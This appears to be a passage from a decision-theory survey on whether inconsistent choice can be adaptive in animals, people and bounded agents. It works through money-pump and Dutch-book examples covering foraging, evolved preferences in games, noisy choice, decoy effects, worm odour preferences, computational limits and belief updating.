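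The objection is correct about both examples. Gustafsson warned that if anything can count as part of an outcome, every sequence of choices fits the axioms. But the redescription here can be tested, because it implies, for example, that the bird will switch from A to C if the search time falls below 22 minutes.

The choices an animal usually faces in nature also matter. Tanya Latty, a behavioural ecologist interviewed by Nature News, points out that foraging animals rarely have all their options in front of them at once. They mostly decide whether to eat what they have found or keep looking. An experimenter who puts two foods side by side may be presenting a choice that the animal's habits evolved to handle only indirectly.

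Selection can also fail to remove a real inconsistency because of how genes are inherited. Suppose animals with two different versions of a gene have the best decision rule, while those with two identical copies choose inconsistently and leave 10% fewer offspring. When two animals with the best rule mate, half their young get identical copies on average. The population settles with half of each new generation choosing inconsistently, however long selection continues.

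### What a trader could take from the bird

Even if the bird's choices go in a circle, a trader would find it difficult to exploit them in the bird's own environment. Suppose the bird has picked up an A, and the trader offers to swap it for a B for a small fee. The bird accepts because a B means that the patch will last. If that is true, the bird goes on to eat four Bs, so its fee has bought a much better meal, and it never pays another fee to get back to A.

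If such traders had always been common, their offers would be part of the environment. B would be a less reliable sign that a patch will last, and a bird that maximised its rate of food gain would take this into account. By definition, no other rule could give the bird a higher rate in that environment.

A trader in a new environment, such as a laboratory, can do better. He lets the bird swap A for B, then removes A and offers C before the bird has eaten anything. Once the bird has swapped B for C, he removes B and offers A. The bird would give up as much as 12 units of energy for either of the first two swaps, because it expects a lasting patch, and up to 0.8 units for the last. If the trader takes 0.5 units for each swap, the bird loses 1.5 units per round. After eight rounds, it has A again and has lost 12 units, as much energy as A contains.

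This is a money pump, but it also resembles fraud, because it depends on showing the bird a sign that is no longer true. In *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, Houston, McNamara and Steer describe the general problem that several rules may perform well in the environment where they evolved, but some may perform very badly in a new one.

Whether selection would remove the cycle from the new environment depends on how often the trader appears. Over a 12-hour day, the bird gets 576 units with its cycle and would get 571 with the best fixed ranking. The cycle therefore gains it about 5 units a day, enough to cover its losses from three rounds with the trader. If there are more than three rounds a day, birds with the fixed ranking will leave more offspring. But a bird that learned not to trust B when the trader was around would do better than either, because it would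 keep the 5 units and lose almost nothing to the trader. Selection might well change what the birds learn before it changes how they rank food.

### When average offspring numbers mislead

The bird and the two-day animal both turn out to maximise expected utility. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* argues that selection makes organisms really do depart from this. They behave according to rank-dependent expected utility, a theory in which an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the others. A pessimist in this theory gives bad outcomes weights greater than their probabilities. The paper compares three strategies with the same average fertility and finds that the one with the least variation has the highest fitness.

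Year-to-year variation in the number of offspring slows a population's growth, just as variation in returns slows the growth of an investor's wealth. If every member has two offspring each year and then dies, the population grows fourfold in two years. If each has three in a good year and one in a bad year, the population only triples over one good year and one bad one. This effect alone doesn't require pessimistic weights or any other violation of independence, because an animal that maximised the expected logarithm of its number of offspring would also prefer the steady strategy, and it would be an expected-utility maximiser.

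### Preferences that evolve in games

Preferences can bring an advantage in a game because other players, unlike weather or patches of food, can react to them. A shopkeeper known to enjoy revenge, for instance, may have fewer thefts than one who would calculate whether chasing a thief was worth the trouble.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya modelled how preferences evolve. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs and play a game whose payoffs determine how many offspring they have. A player's type is their preferences over the results of the game. These preferences may differ from the payoffs, for example when a player also cares about the other's success. The players see each other's types and play a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player would want to change alone. Types that get higher payoffs become more common.

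An outcome is stable in this model if all the types present earn the same and no rare new type can earn more. This condition is demanding because it must hold for every equilibrium the new type might reach with the types already present.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya proved that a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would earn more if both players used it. If the residents of a population earn less than they could, newcomers can act like residents when they meet residents and play the efficient strategy when they meet each other. The newcomers do as well as the residents in most meetings and better in the rest, so they spread.

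Their players could have any preferences over results but had to maximise expected utility. Von Widekind (2005), in *Evolution of Non-Expected Utility Preferences*, drops this requirement, so his players can violate independence. Their preferences must still be complete, transitive and continuous, and they may never rank a mixture of two of their own strategies below both strategies.

This makes a difference in one of his examples, a prisoner's dilemma with an unusually large reward for defecting against a cooperator. The table shows what a player earns.

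| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| The player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| The player defects | 10 | 1 |

If both players cooperate with probability p, independently of each other, each earns on average

3p² + 10p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 8p − 6p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 3⅔. Always cooperating earns each of them only 3. When one cooperates and the other defects, they earn a total of 10, or 5 each on average, so having this happen fairly often is efficient.

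### Why expected-utility players can't hold the efficient outcome

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya show that players in a stable population must cooperate with probability 2/3 when they meet their own type. An expected-utility maximiser will mix two actions only if it is indifferent between them, because the expected utility of mixing is a weighted average of the two actions' expected utilities. If one action were better, the maximiser would choose it every time. A maximiser that mixes must therefore be just as content to cooperate always, or never, against an opponent that cooperates with probability 2/3.

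A newcomer can take advantage of this. Suppose it has no preferences about the game and happens to cooperate with probability 2/3. Any response from the resident then gives a Nash equilibrium, and the newcomer's earnings depend on which equilibrium they reach.

| Probability that the resident cooperates | Newcomer earns | Resident earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⅓ | 7 |
| 2/3 | 3⅔ | 3⅔ |
| 1 | 5⅓ | 2 |

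In the last row, the newcomer earns more than the residents earn from each other, so it spreads, which makes the efficient outcome unstable. Only efficient outcomes can be stable, so a population of expected-utility maximisers has no stable outcome in this game.

Von Widekind finds a type that blocks the newcomer. It defects with certainty unless its opponent cooperates with probability exactly 2/3. Against such an opponent, it is indifferent between all cooperation probabilities from 0 to 2/3 and prefers them to higher ones. Two players of this type can both cooperate with probability 2/3. If a newcomer does anything else, the resident defects and the newcomer earns at most 1. If the newcomer cooperates with probability 2/3, the resident may cooperate with any probability from 0 to 2/3, so only the first two rows of the table and cases between them are possible. The newcomer then earns at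 most 3⅔, and never more than the resident it is playing.

This type must violate independence. It is indifferent between always defecting and defecting with probability 1/3 and cooperating with probability 2/3. Under independence, it would have to be indifferent between defecting and cooperating, but it prefers to defect.

Such a player is exploitable. Suppose it rolls a die and plans to cooperate on four of the six faces. When one of those four comes up, it would rather defect, so it should be willing to pay a small fee to switch. It would then have paid to defect, which it could have done for free without rolling the die. Gustafsson showed how to pump agents that violate independence in this milder way.

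The model avoids this because players choose a mixture once and carry it out. If two players of this type reconsidered after rolling the die, they would both defect and earn 1 each. So the stable outcome requires something like resolute choice, or the kind of memory that leads Machina's mother to abide by her coin toss. A player with either can violate independence and still do well in a population where no expected-utility maximiser can sustain the efficient outcome.

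Von Widekind proves that every symmetric game with two players and two actions has a stable outcome if his wider range of types is available. This doesn't show that expected-utility maximisers disappear, because a rare one that also cooperates with probability 2/3 may earn the same as the residents, and his definition of stability doesn't cover how the population changes over time.

In some games, players can sustain efficient play without violating independence. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator were 5 instead of 10, always cooperating would be efficient, and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's players could sustain it. Their players generally fail to sustain the efficient strategy only where it is a mixture, with a special kind of symmetric game as an exception.

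The model also excludes some of the best-known alternatives to expected utility, including rank-dependent theory with pessimistic agents. A pessimist who is indifferent between two actions can strictly dislike mixing them. Von Widekind gives a game in which both players earn 20 or 10 if they choose different actions, and 1 or 0 if they choose the same one. Two pessimists of the same type have no equilibrium in which they behave alike, so his theorem doesn't apply to them. The result shows that some violations of independence can be useful in evolution, but not that selection favours the ones people commonly display.

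### Seeing preferences and faking them

All of this depends on players knowing each other's preferences. Von Widekind notes that if types were hidden, players who maximised their own payoff should do best, since every type would face the same distribution of opponents' actions. In his prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects earns 7 on average against opponents who cooperate with probability 2/3. If they can't recognise him, his type spreads until everyone defects and earns 1.

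One defence of the assumption is that players learn about each other through repeated meetings. But the residents in von Widekind's example have to recognise a cooperation probability of exactly 2/3. An observer who watches an opponent play 100 times will typically misjudge how often it cooperates by about five percentage points. A newcomer that cooperated 60% of the time could easily pass for a resident. If residents treated it as one, it would earn 4 per game, more than their 3⅔.

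*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* points out that players often have an incentive to send false signals about their preferences. A player who looked like a resident but always defected would earn 7, the same as if types were hidden. Imitation can therefore destroy an inefficient population, when newcomers copy the residents and cooperate among themselves, or an efficient one, when newcomers copy the residents' appearance and defect.

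The same paper argues that evolutionary models should also lower an animal's payoff for complicated behaviour, since the animal has to learn and carry out its strategy. A newcomer that imitates residents but treats its own kind differently needs a more complicated strategy than one that always takes the same action. In von Widekind's game, suppose all residents defect and earn 1, and 1% of the population are newcomers that defect against residents but cooperate with probability 2/3 among themselves. The newcomers earn on average only 0.027 more than the residents. If having to recognise each other lowers their payoff by more than that, they can't spread, and the inefficient population survives. Von Widekind's own type would have its payoff lowered in a similar way, because it has to measure its opponent's behaviour and respond to it.

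In a single game, such costs favour players with one fixed action over players who work out which action serves their preferences. Across many different games, a separate rule for each can have a higher total cost than a single set of preferences applied everywhere. In the paper's numerical experiments, when game-specific rules are costly enough, the population evolves towards players who maximise a utility function that also gives some weight, positive or negative, to the other player's payoff. These players win because they need fewer rules, and nobody in the model runs a money pump.

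## Can inconsistent choice be the best policy for a noisy or limited agent?

Most of the agents so far choose the same option whenever they face the same choice. People and animals often don't. They have limited time and noisy nervous systems, so they sometimes take the worse of two options and choose differently the next time. This is stochastic choice. A common model of it makes the probability of choosing option x proportional to the exponential of its utility:

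P(x) = exp(βU(x)) / Σ exp(βU(y))

The sum runs over all available options y, and β measures how strongly the agent favors better options. In a choice between two options whose values differ by 1 unit, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always picking the best option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that AI researchers call this rule Boltzmann rationality and use it to infer what people want from their choices.

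### What it costs to choose sharply

The rule can be the best policy for an agent whose deliberation takes effort. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) treats deliberation as a search in which the agent inspects options at random until it finds one that is good enough. If a fraction p of the options are good enough, this takes 1/p inspections on average. The paper requires the effort assigned to a search to depend only on p, to rise as p falls, and to add up over stages, so that narrowing the options to a half and then to a quarter of that half takes as much effort as narrowing them to an eighth at once. The only continuous function that meets these conditions is −(1/β) ln p, where 1/β is the effort per unit of information.

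Suppose the agent would choose x with probability Q(x) if it didn't deliberate, and with probability P(x) if it did. Its expected utility minus its information cost is then

Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

At the maximum, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one option to another. This means that U(x) − (1/β) ln(P(x)/Q(x)) must be the same for every option, which gives

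P(x) = Q(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If Q is the same for every option, this is the rule above.

Suppose an agent with β = 1 and no initial leaning chooses between two options worth 1 and 0. Always choosing the better option yields 1 minus an information penalty of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which leaves 0.31. Tossing a coin carries no penalty and yields 0.5 on average. Choosing the better option 73% of the time leaves 0.62 after the penalty, the most any policy can achieve.

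The reduction in search can be large when there are many options. Ortega and colleagues simulate an agent that chooses among a million policies with utilities between 0 and 1, most of them in the lower half. It inspects policies in random order and accepts one of utility U with probability exp(β(U − 1)). At β = 10, their formulas imply that it inspects about 19 policies and ends up with a utility of 0.89 on average. It would have to inspect all million to be certain of getting the best one. Because the order is random, an adversary also can't predict where the agent will look first and put bad options there.

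Ortega and colleagues argue that working out how much thought a decision deserves is another decision problem, which takes effort of its own and is usually harder than the original. In their model, the agent runs out of resources at a moment it can't predict. So to an outside observer it appears to balance utility against the effort of thinking, even though it never calculates that balance.

We need a weaker notion of consistency for agents like this. Suppose an agent chooses A over B at least half the time, and likewise B over C. Its choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity if it also chooses A over C at least half the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at a rate no lower than the smaller of the other two rates, and strong stochastic transitivity at a rate no lower than the larger. The exponential rule satisfies all three. With utilities of 2, 1 and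 0 for A, B and C, and β = 1, the agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time.

### A leak without a cycle

A trader can still take money from this agent. In an invented example, the agent values two goods equally and has no initial leaning, and the trader repeatedly offers to swap whichever one it holds for the other, for a fee f. If we measure utility in money, accepting is worth f less than refusing, so the agent accepts with probability

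1 / (1 + exp(βf))

The trader earns an average of f / (1 + exp(βf)) per offer. A higher fee earns more from each swap, but the agent accepts fewer swaps. The trader's average earnings are highest at f ≈ 1.28/β, when the agent accepts about 22% of the offers and loses an average of 0.28/β per offer.

| β | Chance of choosing an option that is better by 1 unit | Trader's best fee | Average loss per offer |
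|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.43 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.13 | 0.028 |
| 100 | practically 100% | 0.013 | 0.0028 |

The agent's utilities are consistent, and it would always rather refuse. This isn't strictly a money pump, because the agent doesn't prefer any of the trades it makes, and its loss isn't certain. It has a 9% chance of refusing ten offers in a row at the best fee. But over a thousand offers at β = 10, it will lose about 28 units.

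The leak shrinks rather slowly as the agent chooses more sharply. When β rises from 1 to 10, the agent almost stops making mistakes between options that differ by a full unit, but the leak only falls to a tenth of its earlier value, because the trader lowers his fee to a level where the agent still makes mistakes.

Sharper choice also takes more effort, so the agent's best policy can still leave it exploitable. In Ortega and colleagues' simulation, the number of inspections grows roughly in proportion to β. Suppose each unit of β lowers our agent's payoff by 0.001 per decision, and every decision is an offer from the trader. The agent then minimises 0.28/β + 0.001β by choosing β ≈ 17, and it still loses 0.017 per offer to the trader. If only one decision in ten is an offer from the trader, and reducing this loss is the agent's only reason to choose sharply, the best β falls to about 5 and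 the agent loses more per offer.

A habit of refusing swaps is a less demanding protection. If the agent would keep what it has 99% of the time without deliberating, its greatest average loss per offer falls from 0.28/β to 0.0037/β. But it also misses many good swaps. At β = 10, it is more likely than not to accept a free swap only if the other good is better by at least 0.46 units.

### When a decoy carries information

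Noise has only cost the agent money so far, but an agent that knows its estimates are noisy may be able to earn more by choosing in a way that looks inconsistent. If the agent initially leans equally toward each option, then under the exponential rule, adding a third option doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the first two. But adding a decoy often changes what people choose.

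Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, give a simple reason why they might be right to. Suppose the values of A, B and D are independent draws from the same distribution, and the agent knows only that B is better than D. Six rankings were equally likely to begin with, and three of them have B above D:

- B, A, D
- B, D, A
- A, B, D

B is above A in two of the three rankings, so the agent should prefer B to A with 2/3 confidence. If it had instead learned that A was better than D, it should prefer A to B. Comparing A with D therefore helps the agent choose between A and B, even though it never chooses D.

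Suppose, for example, the values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Given that B is better than D, B is worth 67 on average and A is worth 50. An agent that takes B therefore gets 67 on average, compared with 58 for one that ignores the decoy and tosses a coin between A and B.

In Howes and colleagues' full model, an agent chooses among gambles, each with a probability of winning and a prize. The agent multiplies each probability by its prize, with some error, and notes which probabilities and which prizes are larger. It then takes the gamble with the highest expected value given both the calculations and the comparisons.

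They tested this agent on millions of random choices among three gambles, with prizes averaging 100. A perfect chooser would have earned 75.69 on average. Without calculation errors, this agent and one that relied on calculation alone both earned that much. As the errors grew, both earned less, but the agent that also compared probabilities and prizes saw its earnings fall less. In separate simulations based on an experiment by Wedell, the model produced no preference reversals when it calculated without error, and more of them as the errors grew.

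In Wedell's experiment, one of the choices was between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15. The decoy was either a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble in both probability and prize, or a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second in both. In about 20% of such pairs of trials, people chose the gamble that beat the decoy both times, and so reversed their preference when the decoy changed. A decoy that was no closer to one main gamble than to the other had no such effect. After Howes and colleagues adjusted three parameters, their model matched the results to within about 1.2 percentage points on average. When they fitted it only to the switches in the opposite direction, it still predicted the reversals but overestimated them.

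The two main gambles had expected values of $9.96 and $10.05, so people gained or lost almost nothing by switching between them. The experiment is therefore evidence that people make such comparisons, but not that they profit from them. In Pettibone's study of time pressure, people had between 2 and 8 seconds to look at their options, and decoys affected them less when they had less time, which suggests that haste doesn't cause the decoy effect. The model reproduces this result if hurried people make more mistakes when comparing probabilities and prizes.

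Howes and colleagues' agent always maximises expected value given what it has observed, so they conclude that these reversals don't reveal any change in preferences. Its inconsistency disappears once we describe its situation fully, as the foraging bird's does, but the bird's case depends on food appearing or vanishing later.

Whether an agent should follow decoys depends on where they come from. In the example with values between 0 and 100, suppose a seller knows which of A and B is worth less and always adds a decoy that is worse than that option. An agent that follows the decoy then gets 33 on average, while one that tosses a coin gets 50. Compared with tossing a coin, following decoys gains about 8 units when the menu isn't rigged and loses about 17 when it is, so it is the better policy as long as fewer than a third of menus are rigged.

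A seller could also try to profit by showing the agent a decoy worse than B and charging a fee to swap A for B, then showing a decoy worse than A and charging another fee to swap back. This works only if the agent forgets the first decoy. An agent that remembers both knows that A and B are each better than one decoy, so it has no reason to pay for the second swap.

### Cycles that protect against noise

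In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) make the bolder claim that a process producing real preference cycles can be the most accurate one available. In this process, called selective integration, a person compares two options one attribute at a time and adds up the values, but gives less weight to the lower value in each comparison.

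Suppose the person compares three job candidates and halves the lower score each time.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Motivation | Experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |

When the person compares A and B, A counts as 5 + 20 + 30 = 55 and B as 30 + 5 + 10 = 45. B beats C and C beats A by the same scores. As with majority voting across criteria, the option that is better on more criteria has an advantage, though here the size of each difference also matters.

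In the first of four experiments, 28 participants watched two streams of nine bars, with a new pair every 400 milliseconds, and had to choose the stream that was higher on average. In some trials, the streams had equal averages, but stream A was higher than B in six of the nine pairs, B was higher than C in six, and C was higher than A in six. Participants chose A over B 61% of the time, B over C 63% of the time, and C over A 62% of the time. Slowing the bars to one pair per second didn't remove the preference for the stream that was higher in more pairs, and longer sequences made it stronger.

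The first experiment showed each such comparison only once, which is too little to establish that an individual has cyclic preferences. The fourth experiment therefore repeated the same three comparisons many times for each of 21 participants, and 11 participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

Even that doesn't prove that anyone's preferences were cyclic at any one moment. Suppose a person's ranking is A, B, C on a third of occasions, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but the person chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. No mixture of transitive rankings can make these three frequencies add up to more than 200%. A test based on this limit classified only three of the 21 participants as intransitive. Tsetsos and colleagues consider the test too conservative for their task. *Recasting a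 biologically motivated computational model* (2017) connects selective integration to models of transitive preference within a framework of randomly varying utilities.

The argument that selective integration helps depends on where noise enters the decision. Early noise distorts the individual values before the person adds them up, while late noise enters during the adding. Selective integration gives less weight to the lower values, which usually widens the better option's lead in the totals, so late noise is less likely to reverse it. Occasionally, though, this weighting makes the worse option look better.

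In the following invented example, late noise with a standard deviation of 30 affects the difference between the two totals. Candidate A is better in both cases.

| Scores of A and B | A's true lead | A's lead after halving the lower scores | Chance of choosing A with full weights | Chance of choosing A after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 60, 50, 40; B: 50, 40, 45 | 15 | 40 | 69% | 91% |
| A: 70, 40, 40; B: 50, 45, 45 | 10 | −5 | 63% | 43% |

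If the first kind of case is three times as common as the second, a person who gives all scores full weight chooses correctly 68% of the time, and one who halves the lower scores 79% of the time. Without late noise, the figures would be 100% and 75%. Tsetsos and colleagues' simulations show the same pattern. Equal weights are best when there is only early noise. With late noise, the best policy reduces the lower values, and reduces them more as late noise increases. A lot of early noise moves the best policy back towards equal weights, because winning many comparisons is then a less reliable sign of being the better option.

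The participants behaved roughly as this predicts. Across the four experiments (93 participants in total), those with more estimated late noise also gave less weight to the lower values, with correlations of between 0.52 and 0.81. Both estimates came from the same choices, so the fitting method might have created the correlation, but the researchers found almost none (0.03) in simulated data. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* also reports that people's selective weighting adapts to the noise in their decisions, but *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* attributes poor judgements to people's failure to allow for their own noise. The two findings may be compatible, since a person's nervous system can adapt to noise without the person knowing about it.

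Selective integration is best only among the policies a noisy brain can carry out. Tsetsos and colleagues admit that amplifying all the values equally could work better if the amplification were strong enough. In the example above, doubling every score would raise accuracy to 82% without creating any cycles. They assume that brains can't do this because stronger signals use more energy. An engineer may be able to strengthen the signals in a machine, and then wouldn't need to accept the cycles.

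The cycles also add less to a trader's income than the participant's randomness does. Suppose a participant chooses around the cycle 62% of the time and responds to fees according to the exponential rule. A trader who always offers the next option in the cycle can take about 0.40/β per offer. The trader could still take 0.28/β from a participant who chose just as noisily but had no cycle, so about 70% of the trader's income comes from randomness.

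### Two odours in one neuron

Nervous systems also have to fit a wide range of values into a limited range of signals, and this can create inconsistencies that don't themselves benefit the animal. Glimcher (2022) suggests that inconsistent choice reflects the best trade-off between how precisely a brain represents values and the biological resources that precision requires. One way to save resources is normalisation, which scales down a neuron's response to one thing when other things are present. Howes and colleagues describe a model by Soltani and colleagues in which neurons that fire at most a few hundred times per second need normalisation to represent the full range of values an animal encounters.

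The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists know which of them sense which odours. In *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019) put 200 to 400 worms on a plate with spots of two attractive odours and counted how many went to each. In most combinations, adding a third odour did not change the worms' relative preference between the first two.

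The exceptions arose when the third odour affected a neuron that sensed the worms' favourite but not its rival. One pair of neurons senses benzaldehyde and another pair senses pyrazine. Adding 2-butanone, which one of the benzaldehyde neurons also senses, weakened the worms' preference for benzaldehyde over pyrazine. Some similar combinations reversed the preference. Mutant worms with two copies of the 2-butanone neuron reversed their preference at lower concentrations. Overlap wasn't always enough, since an odour that affected only the other benzaldehyde neuron had no such effect.

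A simplified calculation shows how normalisation can cause a reversal. Suppose a neuron's response to an odour is the odour's strength divided by the sum of 5 and the total strength of everything the neuron senses. Odour A has strength 10, odour B has strength 8, and different neurons sense them.

| Third odour, strength 5 | Response to A | Response to B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10/15 = 0.67 | 8/13 = 0.62 | A |
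| Affects both neurons | 10/20 = 0.50 | 8/18 = 0.44 | A |
| Affects only A's neuron | 10/20 = 0.50 | 8/13 = 0.62 | B |

Unlike the decoys in Howes and colleagues' model, the third odour doesn't seem to give the worm useful information. The worms found benzaldehyde mixed with 2-butanone more attractive than benzaldehyde alone, which is evidence against the idea that they avoid the mixture as a sign of something harmful. Cohen and colleagues considered that explanation, but describe the inconsistency as a bug. Normalisation may still be worth having if the bug is rare enough.

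Full cycles seem to be rare. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports one robust cycle among three odours, in which the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The few worms that chose trimethylthiazole over diacetyl in one test mostly chose diacetyl in the next, so the cycle didn't result from different worms having different rankings. But of the 243 sets of three different stimuli that the researchers could classify with confidence, only 3% formed a full cycle. An exploiter who didn't know which neurons were involved would have to test dozens of combinations to find one.

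### Too many decisions to compute

Even an agent without noise may be unable to choose consistently because doing so takes too much computation. A person's decisions affect each other, so satisfying the axioms across a whole life means choosing the best combination of decisions. Fifty yes-or-no decisions have about a million billion combinations. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Checking every combination doesn't meet this standard, because each additional yes-or-no decision doubles the number of combinations.

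In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) adds a tractability requirement to the axioms of expected utility. This requirement rules out only behaviour that computer scientists think is fundamentally hard to compute. He proves that tractable choices that satisfy the axioms look the same as some form of choice bracketing, in which the agent splits its decisions into groups and deals with each group separately. He then shows that an agent with limited computing power can be objectively better off if it uses heuristics that would not look rational to an outside observer.

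Narrow bracketing, or judging decisions one at a time, can leave an agent worse off when the decisions affect each other. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) shows that it always leads to the same choices as judging the decisions together only if the agent's preferences are additive, which for several goods means that utility is linear.

Suppose a worker's discomfort, in dollars, is the square of the number of tasks she does in a day. An employer offers her three tasks for $10, and separately another three tasks for $10. Taken alone, each offer pays $10 for $9 of discomfort, so she accepts both. Together they pay $20 for $36 of discomfort, leaving her $16 worse off than if she had refused both. Her choices satisfy the axioms, and to an observer they fit a utility function in which each contract causes $9 of discomfort, but she loses because that isn't her real utility function.

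Another invented example shows how an inconsistent heuristic can do better. A health service can open two clinics and wants to reach as many of six villages as possible.

| Site | Villages it would serve |
|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Q | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| X | 1, 2, 3 |
| Y | 4, 5, 6 |

If the service judges each site alone, it opens P and Q and reaches four villages. This method is consistent, because it gives each site a fixed score and adds the scores. The best choice is X and Y, which reaches all six villages. Finding the best combination may be impossible in a larger case, because there are about 126 trillion ways to choose 25 sites out of 50. A greedy heuristic takes the site that serves the most villages, then the one that adds the most new ones. Here it opens P and then X or Y, which reaches five villages. However large the problem, this heuristic reaches at least 63% as many villages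 as the best choice.

The greedy service is inconsistent. If P and Q aren't for sale, it opens X and Y. If P is also for sale, it opens P and X, even though X and Y are still available and together reach more villages. But it still does better than the consistent service that judges each site alone.

This inconsistency doesn't make the service easy to pump. Finding the best combination is hard, but the service can easily count how many villages a given combination reaches. If it has X and Y and someone offers to replace Y with P for a fee, it can see that the swap would reduce its reach from six villages to five. An agent that trades only when its total value rises by more than the fee can never be led in a circle at a loss, even if it chose its starting point badly.

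One reply to Camara's argument is that a good approximation to expected utility leaves little to exploit. This holds for an agent that can value what it has exactly, or that makes an estimate once and keeps it, but an agent that makes a new estimate before every trade can lose a lot. Suppose two goods are each worth 100, and the agent's estimates are off by at most 1%. When it values its own good at 99 and the other at 101, a trader can charge it almost 2 to swap. If the errors are later reversed, the trader can charge it almost 2 to swap back. After fifty such swaps, the agent has lost nearly 100, which is as much as either good is worth. If it had kept its first estimates, it would have lost at most 2.

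A trader who wants to exploit an agent has limited computing power too. If the agent makes mistakes only on hard problems, the trader may find it just as hard to work out which offers to make. But he has an advantage if he sets the problem himself. He can multiply two large primes, show the agent the product and sell it bets on the last digit of the smaller factor, which he knows and the agent can't compute. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences would lose these bets too if it couldn't factor the number, unless it was suspicious enough to decline them.

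## Does adapting to new information make an agent exploitable?

When an agent changes its mind, it values the same bet differently before and after. A trader may be able to profit from the difference, depending on how the agent revises its probabilities. The standard method is Bayes's rule, which sets the new probability of a hypothesis to the old probability that the hypothesis and the new evidence are both true, divided by the old probability of the evidence.

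Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, and a test is positive 75% of the time if the drug works and 25% of the time if it doesn't. A positive result is 50% likely, and it raises the probability that the drug works to 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75. A negative result lowers it to 0.25. An investor who overreacts might move to 0.9 or 0.1, and one who underreacts might move to 0.6 or 0.4.

A bookmaker who knows how the overreacting investor will respond can make a Dutch book against her by dealing with her twice. Before the test, he buys a ticket from her for 0.75 that returns 1 if the drug works, and they agree to cancel the deal if the test is negative. He also sells her, for 0.075, a ticket that returns 0.15 if the test is positive. Both prices are fair by her opinions before the test. If the test is positive, he sells the first ticket back to her for 0.90, which she now thinks it is worth.

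| Test result | Her gain on the first ticket | Her gain on the second ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.75 − 0.90 = −0.15 | 0.15 − 0.075 = 0.075 | −0.075 |
| Negative | 0 (cancelled) | −0.075 | −0.075 |

An investor who underreacts loses just as much, because the bookmaker sells her the first ticket for 0.75 before the test and buys it back for 0.60 after a positive result. Only an investor who would trade the ticket back at 0.75 avoids a loss.

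*Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) proves that, when the number of possible states is finite, an agent's initial probabilities are safe from money pumps if and only if they lead to its later probabilities by Bayes's rule. It is not enough for the initial probability of every event to lie between the lowest and highest probability that the agent might later give it. For example, suppose an agent gives three states probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9, but will give the first 0.9 and the second 0.1 if it learns that the third is not the actual state. Because it initially considers the second state impossible, it would pay up to 0.1 for a bet that gains 1 in the first state and loses 9 in the second. If it then rules out the third state, it considers the reverse bet fair and takes that too, which cancels the first bet. If the third state is the actual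 one, the first bet pays nothing. Either way, the agent loses whatever it paid for the first bet.

### Too much reaction or too little

The bookmaker in these examples has unusual advantages, because he deals with the agent both before and after the evidence arrives, sees the evidence himself, and knows what mistake the agent will make. *The Perils of Overreaction* (Von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) considers a weaker opponent. This seller shares the agent's initial probabilities and knows how it updates, but he doesn't see the evidence and makes his offers only after the agent has seen it.

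They count an agent as exploitable if the seller can make its expected loss, calculated with the correct probabilities, as large as he likes. Any expected loss is enough, because he can multiply the stakes. This is a weaker kind of exploitation than a money pump, since the agent may get lucky and win.

The overreacting investor is exploitable in this sense. Suppose the seller always offers to sell her, for 0.85, a ticket that pays 1 if the drug works. After a positive test, she thinks the ticket is worth 0.90 and buys it, although it is worth only 0.75. After a negative test, she refuses. She buys in half the rounds and loses an average of 0.10 each time, so her average loss is 0.05 per round. The table shows the average gain per round at several prices for her, for an investor who underreacts, and for one who updates correctly.

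| Price of the ticket | Updates correctly | Overreacts | Underreacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.30 |

The investor who underreacts makes mistakes too. At a price of 0.70 she passes up a good ticket after a positive test, and at 0.30 she buys a bad one after a negative test. But she buys the bad ticket only because her opinion has stayed too close to 0.5, so it must cost less than 0.5. Since the drug works half the time, buying a ticket at that price after every test is profitable on average. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that if an agent underreacts to every possible piece of evidence, no menu of offers, however long, can give it an expected loss.

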